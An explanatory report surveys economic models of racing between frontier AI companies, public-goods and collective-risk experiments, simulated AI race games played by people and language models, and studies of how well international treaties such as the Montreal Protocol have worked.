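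A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If one company cuts to 10% instead, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

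Rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is large. It must be more than three times the value that each company would have anyway if there are three companies, and more than eight times if there are four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a more encouraging response. If one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026). In both models, a common rule is attractive to the companies themselves, which may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation.

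Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company has as much reason to hurry as before. Audits might still push companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by raising capability research to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. Without that response, the probability would fall further. Real companies could not afford to respond this way, but companies in the model ignore revenue from customers. Gan therefore probably overstates how much of the benefit of safety work would be lost to faster racing.

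In theory, having every company publish its capabilities findings immediately would work as well as a common rule. No company could get ahead, so each would be deciding how fast to move the whole industry and would choose the same pace as under a common rule. According to Gan, real open-source releases fall short of this because they come after a delay, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out misuse by people who download an AI model, which is the main objection to releasing one.

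### Does adding companies make the race more dangerous?

Gan models the effect of adding companies under two assumptions about the hazard. The first is that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many companies there are. Each additional company then reduces the share of the harm that any one company takes into account, and adds another rival it could take the prize from. The threshold for delay rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. In the model, two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. Four or five companies put in 95%, the most they can, and the probability is 81%.

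If each company brings its own hazard, Gan's formula gives thresholds of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five companies, so adding companies barely changes how hard each one races. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, because a catastrophe could start at more companies.

In both versions, every newcomer brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies, and each company splits its part between speed and safety. They also find that having more companies is dangerous, because more of the pool then goes to speed. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because companies spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing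 power could therefore do harm in an industry with few companies, at least if it left them with less to spend on safety.

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of companies. In Polborn's (2025) model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each company decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the company with the loosest restrictions. A company that is stricter than its rivals falls behind without making anyone safer, so all the companies end up equally strict, at a level determined by the company that most wants to win.

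In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The exponent α measures how much a technical advantage matters. With α = 3, a 10% stronger technology raises a company's odds of beating a rival by a third. With α = 30, it multiplies those odds by about 17.

| Number of companies | Probability of catastrophe, α = 3 | Probability of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
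| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The danger is greatest with two competitors. As rivals are added, slightly loosening its safety precautions is less likely to win a company the contest, but a catastrophe remains about as bad for the company that causes it. These figures describe the best equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every company is completely reckless, because no company can reduce the risk by holding back alone.

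The models disagree because they make different assumptions about safety. In Polborn's model, the only downside of restraint is a weaker technology, and a tenth company adds no danger unless it is more reckless than the other nine. If safety needs scarce resources, or if each company's work is dangerous by itself, more companies make the race riskier. Both conditions probably hold for frontier AI, which supports the view that fragmentation is dangerous, though less strongly than Gan's jump from 53% to 81% suggests.

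Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company may delay its release to learn from a rival's experience. This is a form of free riding that reduces the waiting company's risk.

### The argument that rivals cannot restrain themselves

Suppose that releasing a powerful AI has an 80% chance of earning the company that releases it 10 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company 50. The expected value is −2, so a company alone in the market would not release it. But if a rival is about to release the same system and take the gain, a company that waits can expect −10, so it does better by going first. If the catastrophe cost 100 instead of 50, the company could expect −12 from going first and −20 from waiting, so it would still go first.

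*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe harms a company equally whether the company or its rival causes it, so the harm cancels out of the company's decision whether to go ahead. Tan calls the conditions under which companies go ahead despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Tan also expects smaller disasters not to stop the race, since the winner would still take nearly everything. The remedies are to make the company that causes the harm pay for it, so that the harm no longer cancels out, or to share the prize with the loser.

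Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar once the number of companies passes a critical level. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

This reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. If the rival would wait whenever the company did, the company would be choosing between −2 for going ahead and 0 for waiting, and both would hold back. Whether this is realistic depends on whether companies can observe and respond to each other.

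### When rivals do restrain themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a full stop (0) to racing (1). A safety threshold, representing what researchers know how to make safe, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

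A company's profits grow in proportion to α for each unit of its own capability and shrink in proportion to β for each unit of its rival's. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one company races and the rival's path stays the same, the gain is larger, (1 − g)α. What the companies do depends on how these gains compare with the hazard of racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two gains are 0.5 and 1:

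| Hazard of racing | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing, because both companies prefer a joint race to joint pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either, because each company will pace if the other does and race if the other does |
| Above 1 | Only pacing, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

In the middle range, a company that is slightly ahead can let its rival catch up because it expects both to pace once they are level. Neither would speed up later, because that would start a race that leaves both worse off. This restraint requires no government or contract. But if both companies expect a race, they will race, even though they would prefer to pace. A public agreement could help here, even without penalties, by changing what each company expects the other to do.

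Higher risk, more patience and faster progress on safety all favour pacing. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies would have less to gain by going faster than safety allows. If capabilities start far beyond the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

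So rivals can sometimes restrain themselves out of self-interest, contrary to what Tan's model suggests. The conditions are demanding, however: there are only two companies, they agree on how large the risk is, neither has to pay for the progress on safety, and each can see what the other is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh examine that last condition by supposing that a company's new models stay hidden for some time before release. A company that secretly starts to race can then build a lead that its rival notices too late to erase. The longer the delay, the more tempting this is. The example assumes a constant hazard and the discount rate used elsewhere in the paper. Under their formula, pacing can then survive a delay about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, and any delay when the hazard is above 1. Companies that fear a catastrophe less therefore need to see more of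 each other's work. An evaluator working inside the company, such as someone from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could provide this by reporting on progress before release.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models a race in which a company that stops can't start again. In this model, if every company sees a stop immediately, the race ends at a limited level of capability. This holds for any number of companies. The last one still racing would choose to stop, so the one before it knows that its own stop will be followed, and so on back to the first. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, all of them may race until disaster strikes, because a company that stopped would lose ground while its rivals carried on unaware.

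Faster news does not always help, because a company that expects to learn quickly that a rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first. Trust also matters, because every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each company thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop.

### Which factor does most of the work

| Model | More companies | Larger gain from being ahead | Catastrophe seen as more likely or worse | Rivals' progress easier to see |
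|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more dangerous | More dangerous | Safer | Usually more dangerous |
| Polborn | Safer, beyond two | More dangerous | Safer | Not modelled |
| Gan | More dangerous | More dangerous | Slower race | Not modelled, but publishing all findings makes the race much slower |
| Tan | Only two | More dangerous | No restraint | Slower race at first, but unstable near the end |
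| Fudenberg and Koh | Only two | Favours racing | Favours pacing | Favours pacing |

The gain from being ahead is the only factor that works in the same direction in all five models, and it also has a large effect. In Gan's model, making a lead count half as much reduces the probability of catastrophe about as much as removing one of the three companies (to 49% and 53%, respectively). In Polborn's, going from a mild contest to a decisive one has a far larger effect than going from two companies to ten.

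Perceived risk restrains companies in every model except Tan's, which assumes that a rival will go ahead anyway. But companies have to share that perception, because Polborn finds that the most eager company determines everyone's restrictions, so a single company that thinks the danger is small could undo the caution of the rest. A RAND model of competition between countries is also based on perceptions. It compares the expected benefit of being first with the perceived danger, and suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

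Race models differ on transparency mostly because they make different assumptions about timing. Knowing that a rival is close behind is dangerous when teams make one irreversible choice, but it helps when companies can slow down together and detect cheating. Frontier developers release several models a year and can change course between releases, so the case for transparency is stronger, except perhaps in the last stage of a race.

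The number of companies has the least consistent effect. It is also different from the number of parties in a negotiation, since leaving a hundred countries out of the talks would not reduce the number of companies in the race. In Gan's first version, the threshold under a common rule is the same for two companies as for five, so the number of companies affects only how fast they go without a common rule. It could also affect how hard it is to agree on a rule, but none of these models includes that bargaining.

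## Experiments on cooperation in groups and in simulated AI races

The theories and models described so far mostly assume that each party works out what is best for itself. Experimenters can test this by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the same games. They can also change one feature at a time, such as the number of players, which nobody can do with real negotiations.

### Do larger groups contribute less?

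In a standard public-goods experiment, each member of a group receives some money every round and chooses how much to keep and how much to put in a shared account. Each dollar in the shared account pays every member, including the contributor, a fixed amount called the personal return. If the personal return is 30 cents, someone who contributes a dollar loses 70 cents overall and gives each of the others 30 cents. As long as the return is below a dollar, a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the size of the group.

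In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. Their 87 experiments had 1,908 participants, who usually played ten rounds. Most were students who logged in over several weeks and earned up to three points towards their course grade instead of cash.

Groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when the personal return was 0.30, but size made no clear difference when it was 0.75. Groups of 100 put roughly 30 to 40% of their tokens into the shared account. This probably understates how willing active players were to contribute, because the software recorded zero for anyone who missed a round, and in later rounds 35 to 45% of members were absent. Three sessions with groups of 40 playing for cash produced even higher contributions, so the use of grade points as rewards in other sessions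 does not explain the result.

A likely reason is that a larger group has more to gain from cooperating. With a return of 0.30, full cooperation raises each member's earnings by 10 cents a round in a group of four and by $14.50 in a group of 100. A member who contributes alone loses the same amount in either group.

Olson's argument, however, was about individual shares that shrink as a group grows. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups do worse if each member's return falls as the group grows. The 1994 results are consistent with this, since contributions in groups of 40 fell substantially over the ten rounds when the return was only 0.03.

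In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested very small returns by linking four German laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash. In all, 5,160 people took part. The table shows the average share of their money that players contributed over ten rounds.

| Group size | Return 0.02 | Return 0.04 | Return 0.06 | Return 0.12 | Return 0.25 |
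|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | – | – | 27% |
| 20 | – | – | 12% | – | – |
| 30 | – | 10% | 20% | 26% | – |
| 40 | – | 16% | 19% | 31% | – |
| 60 | 11% | 20% | 26% | – | – |
| 100 | 13% | 23% | – | – | – |

When each member's return per euro contributed was the same, larger groups mostly contributed more. Weimann and colleagues reject the claim that large groups with tiny returns will fail to provide a public good, partly because 100 people with a return of 0.04 contributed nearly as much as eight people with a return of 0.25. But a fairer test of Olson's argument holds the total benefit constant. A euro contributed produces €2 in total both for eight people with a return of 0.25 and for 100 people with a return of 0.02, and in that comparison the larger group contributed only half as much. Cooperation also faded in all groups, with average contributions between 3 and 18% by the tenth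 round.

Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, compared groups of 100 and 1,000 people who played online, one round a day for two weeks. For each unit contributed, every player received 0.1 units in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one, so a contribution produced ten times its value in both. Average contributions were indistinguishable despite the much smaller personal return in the larger group, perhaps because the total benefit was so large.

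Some goods stop improving after enough people have contributed. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) found that groups of intermediate size cooperated most on such goods. A shared testing facility might be one, since it needs a certain budget and gains little from funding beyond that.

These experiments give little reason to think that a large number of participants is enough to cause a stall. The benefit each participant gets from contributions matters more, and when that benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, it does not shrink as more countries join. However, the experiments only measure voluntary contributions. Players did not have to agree on the text of a deal, so the results don't show how hard it is for many parties to negotiate one.

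What players learned about one another also mattered. In some of Pereda and colleagues' groups of 100, players saw how many people had chosen each amount rather than seeing the average contribution. Their choices split between giving everything and giving nothing. In two of these groups, 15% and 21% of players gave at least 80% in every round, compared with 9% in the group that saw only the average. Publishing what each AI company has done might therefore encourage some companies more than publishing an industry average would, but it would also show the others how many were doing nothing.

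### Groups that must reach a target to avoid a catastrophe

In those games, every contribution does a little good. Avoiding a catastrophe may instead require a minimum total effort, with anything less achieving nothing. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed to study this, with climate change in mind. Each of six players starts with €40 and pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it, depending on the version.

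If all six players pay an equal share of €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. Only the 90% version gives players a clear reason to reach the target, and even there only about half of the groups did. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed by a small margin. That is the worst possible result, because the players had given up much of their money and still risked losing the rest.

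Selfishness alone does not explain these failures. If the other five have paid €100 between them, the sixth does far better by paying the last €20 and keeping €20 than by refusing, which leaves €4 on average. But any payment is wasted if the others are going to fall short, so each player has to trust the rest. A group that pays too little early on can recover only if some members later pay more than their share.

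Communication seems to help groups act against shared risks. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups of 3, 7 and 11 people played a similar game, and some could exchange a limited set of messages. As the title indicates, communication overcame the tendency to do nothing. This is some evidence that summits can be useful without producing binding obligations, at least where the parties already want the same outcome.

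Smaller groups may help too. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* had nine people try to raise €180, either as a single group or in three subgroups of three. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that many overlapping efforts at different levels can achieve more than waiting for one global agreement.

### Why an unknown threshold is worse than an unknown loss

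Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, another economist, ran experiments in which some groups did not know this threshold. Players kept cooperating when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

A simplified game shows why. Six players have €60 each, and each loses €30 if together they raise less than €120. If the other five have paid €20 each, it is worth it for the sixth to pay €20 to avoid losing €30. If the loss could instead be anything from €20 to €40, with every amount equally likely, the average loss is still €30, so a player who decides based on the average makes the same choice.

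Suppose instead that the loss is known to be €30, but the target could be anywhere from €90 to €150. Within this range, each extra euro lowers the probability of a catastrophe by one sixtieth, which is worth 50 cents to the person who pays and €3 to the whole group. Below €90, an extra euro achieves nothing. Every player therefore does better by paying nothing, and all of them lose €30. If they had paid €25 each, they would have been safe and €5 better off.

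If players know the threshold, nobody wants to withhold the last contribution, because it decides whether the group avoids disaster. Uncertainty about the threshold brings back the temptation to free ride, because each contribution then improves the odds only slightly. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds can remove that temptation, but in this example a player gains by contributing when the others do only if the range is less than €30 wide. Research that narrowed it from €60 to €40 would still leave everyone contributing nothing.

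Mengesha draws on experiments of this kind to argue that AI developers will invest too little in safety while they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and cannot tell how others would respond. Mengesha attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what others will do. This uncertainty makes matters worse, but in the example above, contributing is a mistake even for a player who knows exactly what everyone else will pay.

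For frontier AI, the location of the threshold is probably harder to establish than the harm from crossing it. Many officials accept that losing control of a powerful system would be terrible, but nobody can say which level of capability would make it likely. Governments could agree on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, but it would not deter companies as a known danger point would. A company could probably exceed it slightly without causing a catastrophe, and its rivals would know that, so the limit would need penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that rivals can pace themselves voluntarily also depends on a safety threshold that both companies can see.

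### A simulated race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, had people play a game much closer to the AI race models. Each participant ran a company competing with one other participant's company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe development by 1.5. The choices also earned a small payoff each round, in experimental units worth £0.02 each:

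| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, or each got 50 if they were tied.

A winner could also suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk if the maximum was 60%. Losers faced no risk of a setback, regardless of how often they had chosen Unsafe.

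The next table shows what each player could expect to earn in a nine-round race if both always made the same choice. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, both players would have done much better by always choosing Safe. But each could profit by choosing Unsafe once, because that is enough to win the whole prize from a rival who always chooses Safe. Even with a 90% maximum, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds creates only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

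Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. But people with a 90% maximum chose Unsafe just as often as those with 60%, and a gambling task that measured their willingness to take risks did not predict how they played.

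The researchers added the 10% version later. Its participants chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for earlier moves and the players' backgrounds. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

The rival's last move had a clearer effect. In one of the main analyses, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time did so about 70% of the time after the rival had chosen Unsafe. The effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that used the method planned in advance. Players who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

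The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the chance of an Unsafe choice from, say, 50% to 57%. This result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that did not separate these cases found no sign that falling behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe.

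Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so reckless players tend to be in front. This can hide any tendency of players to become reckless when they are behind. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving one player a random head start. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for recklessness among players who were behind only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

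They suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment did not vary that pressure. Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize. A setback harmed only the winner, whereas in most of the race models a catastrophe hits every company. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival when they endanger only themselves, and it cannot show whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster they would share.

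### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same race. Each model played against copies of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
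| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but it responded to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied much more than copies of any one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people's games fell into all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people's choices barely differed between these conditions.

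Instructions telling the models that their company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. This suggests that when companies use AI agents to make competitive decisions, the agents' instructions could matter more than the risks they face.

Pham and colleagues also extended the race to three, four and five companies, using two of the models:

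| Unsafe choices | 2 companies | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

There was no steady increase with the number of companies. The largest change was GPT-5.4-nano's jump from two companies to three, but the two-company races were run separately, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

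The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. In each round, the companies divided a fixed benefit of 4 units, and choosing Safe reduced a company's earnings by 1 unit. If all chose Safe, each earned 1 unit with two companies and a third of a unit with three, broke even with four, and lost 0.2 units with five. Isolating the effect of the number of companies would require keeping these payoffs constant, as Isaac and colleagues did with the personal return.

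In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. The pattern reversed when the instructions favoured risk-taking, probably because the copies that chose Unsafe most often had taken the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. More capable models would presumably do better, but they were not given the test. Simulations like these are a cheap way to find ideas for human experiments, but they are poor evidence of how people who run companies would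 behave.

### From volunteers to states and companies

The most obvious difference is that a participant in the AI race experiment could win a few pounds, while a frontier company could gain or lose many billions. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also make winning more attractive. The balance between these effects matters more than the amounts, and the experiment set it arbitrarily by making the final prize worth more than four times as much as nine rounds of the highest possible payoff.

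Reliance on students is less of a worry, at least for the public-goods games. Pereda and colleagues cite an experiment by Diederich and others in which members of the general public played in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Contributions declined more slowly in the larger groups, so the surprising effect of group size is not limited to students.

A more serious limitation is that most of these experiments give everyone the same resources and choices, unlike the states and companies involved in frontier AI. Some researchers have given players in the collective-risk game unequal wealth. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that the poor contributed a disproportionate amount, the reverse of Olson's prediction that the small exploit the great. Poorer players could do this because their money counted as much as anyone else's, but restraint by a country without frontier developers does not count equally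 toward a limit on training runs.

The volunteers in these experiments also answer to no one else when they decide. A government's negotiators need the support of ministers, legislators and often the companies they want to regulate, and a chief executive answers to investors. These people can block an agreement that the negotiators on both sides want. They can also push for one, for example if voters demand safety rules that a company would never have chosen. An anonymous volunteer making a two-minute decision faces neither pressure. Large organisations also have analysts and lawyers to study the consequences of each move, so they may behave more like the calculating players in the models than volunteers do.

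Finally, most of the players could not make agreements or punish one another. Pereda and colleagues point out that cooperation can last in experiments where members can punish particular free riders, although monitoring everyone is difficult and punishing is a burden that members would rather leave to others. States can write treaties, inspect one another and restrict trade, so the decline in contributions from round to round is a better guide to what happens to unenforced promises than to what a well-designed agreement could achieve.

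## Evidence from earlier treaties

States have often had to agree on a treaty's text and persuade a parliament to ratify it, which the volunteers in those experiments never had to do. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution, is a common example of consensus weakening a treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote in 1996 that its members had reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution then increased. Other researchers have since looked for similar patterns across many treaties.

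### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) collected 211 global environmental treaties and protocols open to any country and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They recorded only whether each text contained numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and several other features, because finer scales proved unreliable. They then estimated how the number of ratifications varied with each feature, allowing for a treaty's subject and age.

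| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Financial or technical help for all members | +79% |
| Help for developing countries only | +648% |

Targets seem to deter countries from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement do not. The effects multiply, so a treaty with both targets and help for developing countries would have about five times as many ratifications as one with neither (0.70 for targets × 7.48 for help). Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members. But the figure for help is probably too high, since negotiators who need poor countries to join are also the most likely to offer it.

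The study tests whether demanding treaties keep countries from joining, whereas the usual worry about AI talks is that having many participants makes a text less demanding. If negotiators remove the most demanding provisions before anyone ratifies, those that remain will seem to deter few countries, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries. They also could not distinguish a strict monitoring clause from an empty one.

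The number of ratifications is also a poor measure of a treaty's success. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol, which limits greenhouse gases, are identical on all 14 characteristics in the analysis. The model predicts more ratifications for Montreal (145) than for Kyoto (64) only because Montreal had been open for ratification about ten years longer. Yet Montreal's members eliminated nearly all of the chemicals it covered, while global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after Kyoto.

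Spilker and Koubi, who wrote that study with two others, got a less encouraging result from a similar collection of treaties. They examined ratification of 220 environmental treaties by 162 countries between 1950 and 2000, and found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification. Countries were also less likely to ratify if they needed a supermajority in the legislature. A treaty on frontier AI would face this obstacle in the United States, which has the most frontier developers and requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

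Both studies look for general patterns among countries. If specific obligations reduced an AI treaty's membership by 30%, the loss might hardly matter or might ruin the treaty, depending on whether it included the United States or China.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined earlier studies of what treaties achieved. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to pool, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Of the 53 treaties the team analysed, those on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

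Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that enforcement, meaning penalties such as fining a country or expelling it from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help in those less successful fields. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. This is a warning for AI agreements that rely on companies or governments to publish reports about themselves. It is weaker evidence against the kind of transparency in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company that sees its rival speeding up can respond by speeding up too.

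Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because a country can respond to a broken trade promise by closing its market. Climate treaties lack this option because no country can withhold the benefits of a stable climate from those that break their promises.

The review also found that treaties from larger forums tended to have weaker effects. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team planned to compare treaties by number of countries before doing the analysis, rather than noticing the pattern afterwards. But Poirier and Hoffman call the finding only "suggestive". They think negotiators may weaken a text as they accommodate more countries.

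Subject matter could explain part of the pattern, since treaties from economic organisations did well and those from UN agencies did not. Membership size alone does not separate the two groups, because the World Trade Organization, one of the successful forums, has more than 160 members. The review also measured results in Z-statistics, which show how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a small effect in a large study can score as high as a large effect in a small one.

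A finding of "no measurable effect" is also ambiguous for treaties that aim to prevent rare disasters. If a treaty halved the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%, researchers could not detect the difference from a few decades of peace. An agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe would be just as hard to evaluate.

### Three agreements compared

Individual cases show in more detail how an agreement worked. The Montreal Protocol began with a fairly small membership and narrow scope, while the UN climate talks covered a broad range of issues and included almost every country from the start. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of countries that export nuclear technology.

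| | Montreal Protocol | UN climate talks | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial members | 24 countries and the European Community in 1987 | More than 150 countries in 1992 | Seven exporting countries in 1975 |
| Initial scope | Eight chemicals | Greenhouse gases from the whole economy, adaptation and aid | Exports of nuclear materials and equipment |
| Who bore the cost | Producers and users, with later deadlines and aid for poorer countries | Mainly rich countries under Kyoto; each country sets its own target under the 2015 Paris Agreement | Exporters lost sales; importers accepted conditions |
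| Verification | National reports, backed by measurements of the air | National reports and reviews | Members share information; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects importers |
| Penalty for outsiders | Members stop trading the chemicals with them | None | Members can refuse to supply them |

#### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone talks also started with a text without targets, the Vienna Convention of 1985. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed its members to halving their use of CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Several countries, including the United States and Sweden, had already restricted CFCs. Major producers such as Britain, France and Japan were reluctant but joined anyway, so the small initial group included most of the industry. Members later tightened the limits and extended them to more chemicals, and the treaty now includes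 every UN member state.

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich and poor countries both made binding, measurable commitments to phase out ozone-depleting substances, but with different deadlines (Stimson Center, *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*). A fund paid for new chemicals and training in poorer countries. Some American companies were already patenting substitutes and expected to profit from a faster switch (*Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*). The phase-out eventually reached 98% of these substances (*Lessons for COP30*, from the news site Earth.Org).

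CFC production most closely resembles frontier AI in its small number of producers. Only a limited number of factories could make CFCs in the late 1980s, so monitoring production was feasible, according to *LAWS666*, a set of law-course notes. The supply of advanced chips is similarly concentrated, so the CFC treaty's trade restrictions could be copied for chips. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would let members sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members. It proposes tighter limits on manufacturing equipment than on chips, to guard against a country joining, building a chip industry and then leaving.

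A major difference between CFCs and frontier AI is the availability of substitutes. A company that stopped making CFCs could sell another chemical that kept food just as cold. AI developers have no such option if the danger comes from the capability that customers are paying for.

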